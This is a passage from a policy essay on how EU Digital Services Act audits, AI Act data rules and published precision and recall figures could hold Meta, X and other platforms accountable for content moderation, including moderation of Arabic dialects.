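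EY also let the companies interpret the law. Under its agreement with Meta, it would not offer legal interpretations, and its report often used Meta's definitions as the standard for compliance. EY skipped fourteen provisions for Facebook, including the main rules on risk assessment, because the European Commission was already investigating them. Meta reported that it fully complied with over 90% of the 54 provisions evaluated, according to MSPoweruser's *Meta's DSA compliance reached "90%" across 54 evaluated sub-articles*. That result is much less impressive if the skipped provisions were the hardest to meet.

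X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was tougher. Albert reports that it gave X negative opinions on risk management and found gaps in how X had assessed its content moderation, recommender systems and advertising. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations in these areas, arguing that the law was unclear and that the Commission might reach a different conclusion. X then hired a new auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion in the second round on matters under investigation.

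X's argument has some merit, since a company could spend heavily on a change the Commission later rejects. But investigations and appeals can take years, and under this approach the audit provides the least information about the platforms regulators suspect most.

The risk assessments did not improve much either. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in how the November 2025 reports dealt with public debate and elections. The audits have made some company standards public, such as the 72 hours that Facebook considers "timely" for handling a complaint, but there is little sign that they have led platforms to correct biased training data.

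Outside researchers could fill some of this gap under Article 40. But in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok may have made data access so burdensome that researchers got partial or unreliable data, according to PPC Land's *EU finds TikTok and Meta in breach of Digital Services Act*.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 deals with training data more directly. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data and to examine it for possible biases. A rule like this could have prompted Facebook to look for missing Arabic dialects before it offered translations.

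But the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and doesn't include translating posts, generating stickers or ordinary content moderation. Most of the rules for high-risk uses were originally due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, which would make little difference to these platform tools.

A separate EU rule requires companies to publish a summary of the training content of their general-purpose models, including large language models that can translate or moderate posts. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released earlier. The Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A classifier built for a single task will normally fall outside this rule.

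The summary can reveal where a company got its data, but the company doesn't have to make that data representative. It could comply by truthfully describing a collection with almost no colloquial Arabic.

### Can stronger audits avoid the usual objections?

Platforms choose and pay their auditors, which is the most obvious objection to the audits. The law bans fees that depend on the result and limits how long an auditor can work for the same company. These rules help, but they didn't prevent X from replacing a critical auditor with a more cautious one. A regulator could choose the auditor and bill the platform.

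Platforms have good reason to keep some training data and filter rules confidential from the public, but not from an auditor. The European Commission requires companies to justify each redaction and does not allow them to declare a whole risk assessment confidential. Publishing low recall for one language could show abusers where they are least likely to be caught, but publishing precision carries much less risk.

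The amount of review work also depends on the measure. Estimating a precision of about 96% to within two percentage points takes roughly 370 flagged posts. Doing this for 24 languages and ten Arabic dialects would take about 12,600 posts, or 210 hours of work at one minute each. Measuring recall takes far more work because reviewers must look for violations the software missed. If one post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a random sample would need 370,000 posts to include 370 violations. Large platforms can easily do the reviews needed to measure precision, and smarter sampling can reduce the number needed for recall.

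Weak enforcement is a more serious problem. KPMG, itself an auditor under the Act, counted 15 European investigations, of which only three had concluded. Two ended in binding commitments and the third in a €120 million fine, imposed on X in December 2025 for breaching transparency rules. The Brazilian electoral court, by contrast, obtained Meta's refusal rates for both presidential candidates within weeks of its first order.

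Regulators with more power could also use it to influence what people say. The US government calls the Digital Services Act a tool of censorship, according to Tech Policy Press. The concern extends beyond American conservatives. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, a European commissioner wrote to platforms urging them to watch for illegal content and disinformation. Thirty digital rights groups questioned his reading of the law. Human Rights Watch also criticised Israel's Cyber Unit for asking platforms to remove posts without a court order.

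Requiring a platform to publish error rates is much less intrusive than telling it what to remove, because the platform's own rules can define an error. But the choice of measure can still affect speech. A regulator that punishes only low recall (too much abuse missed) encourages platforms to remove more posts, and one that punishes only low precision (too many removals that were wrong) encourages them to leave more abuse up. Publishing both measures for each language would show that trade-off without letting an official rule on individual posts.

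Meta's strongest defence is that it must protect both free expression and safety in conflicts involving organisations under US sanctions. It also commissioned BSR's review voluntarily and published the criticism. Other platforms have had less scrutiny of this kind, so Meta's long record doesn't prove that its systems are the worst. Meta could greatly strengthen its defence by publishing the same figures for Arabic dialects and Hebrew that it already produces for Maltese.
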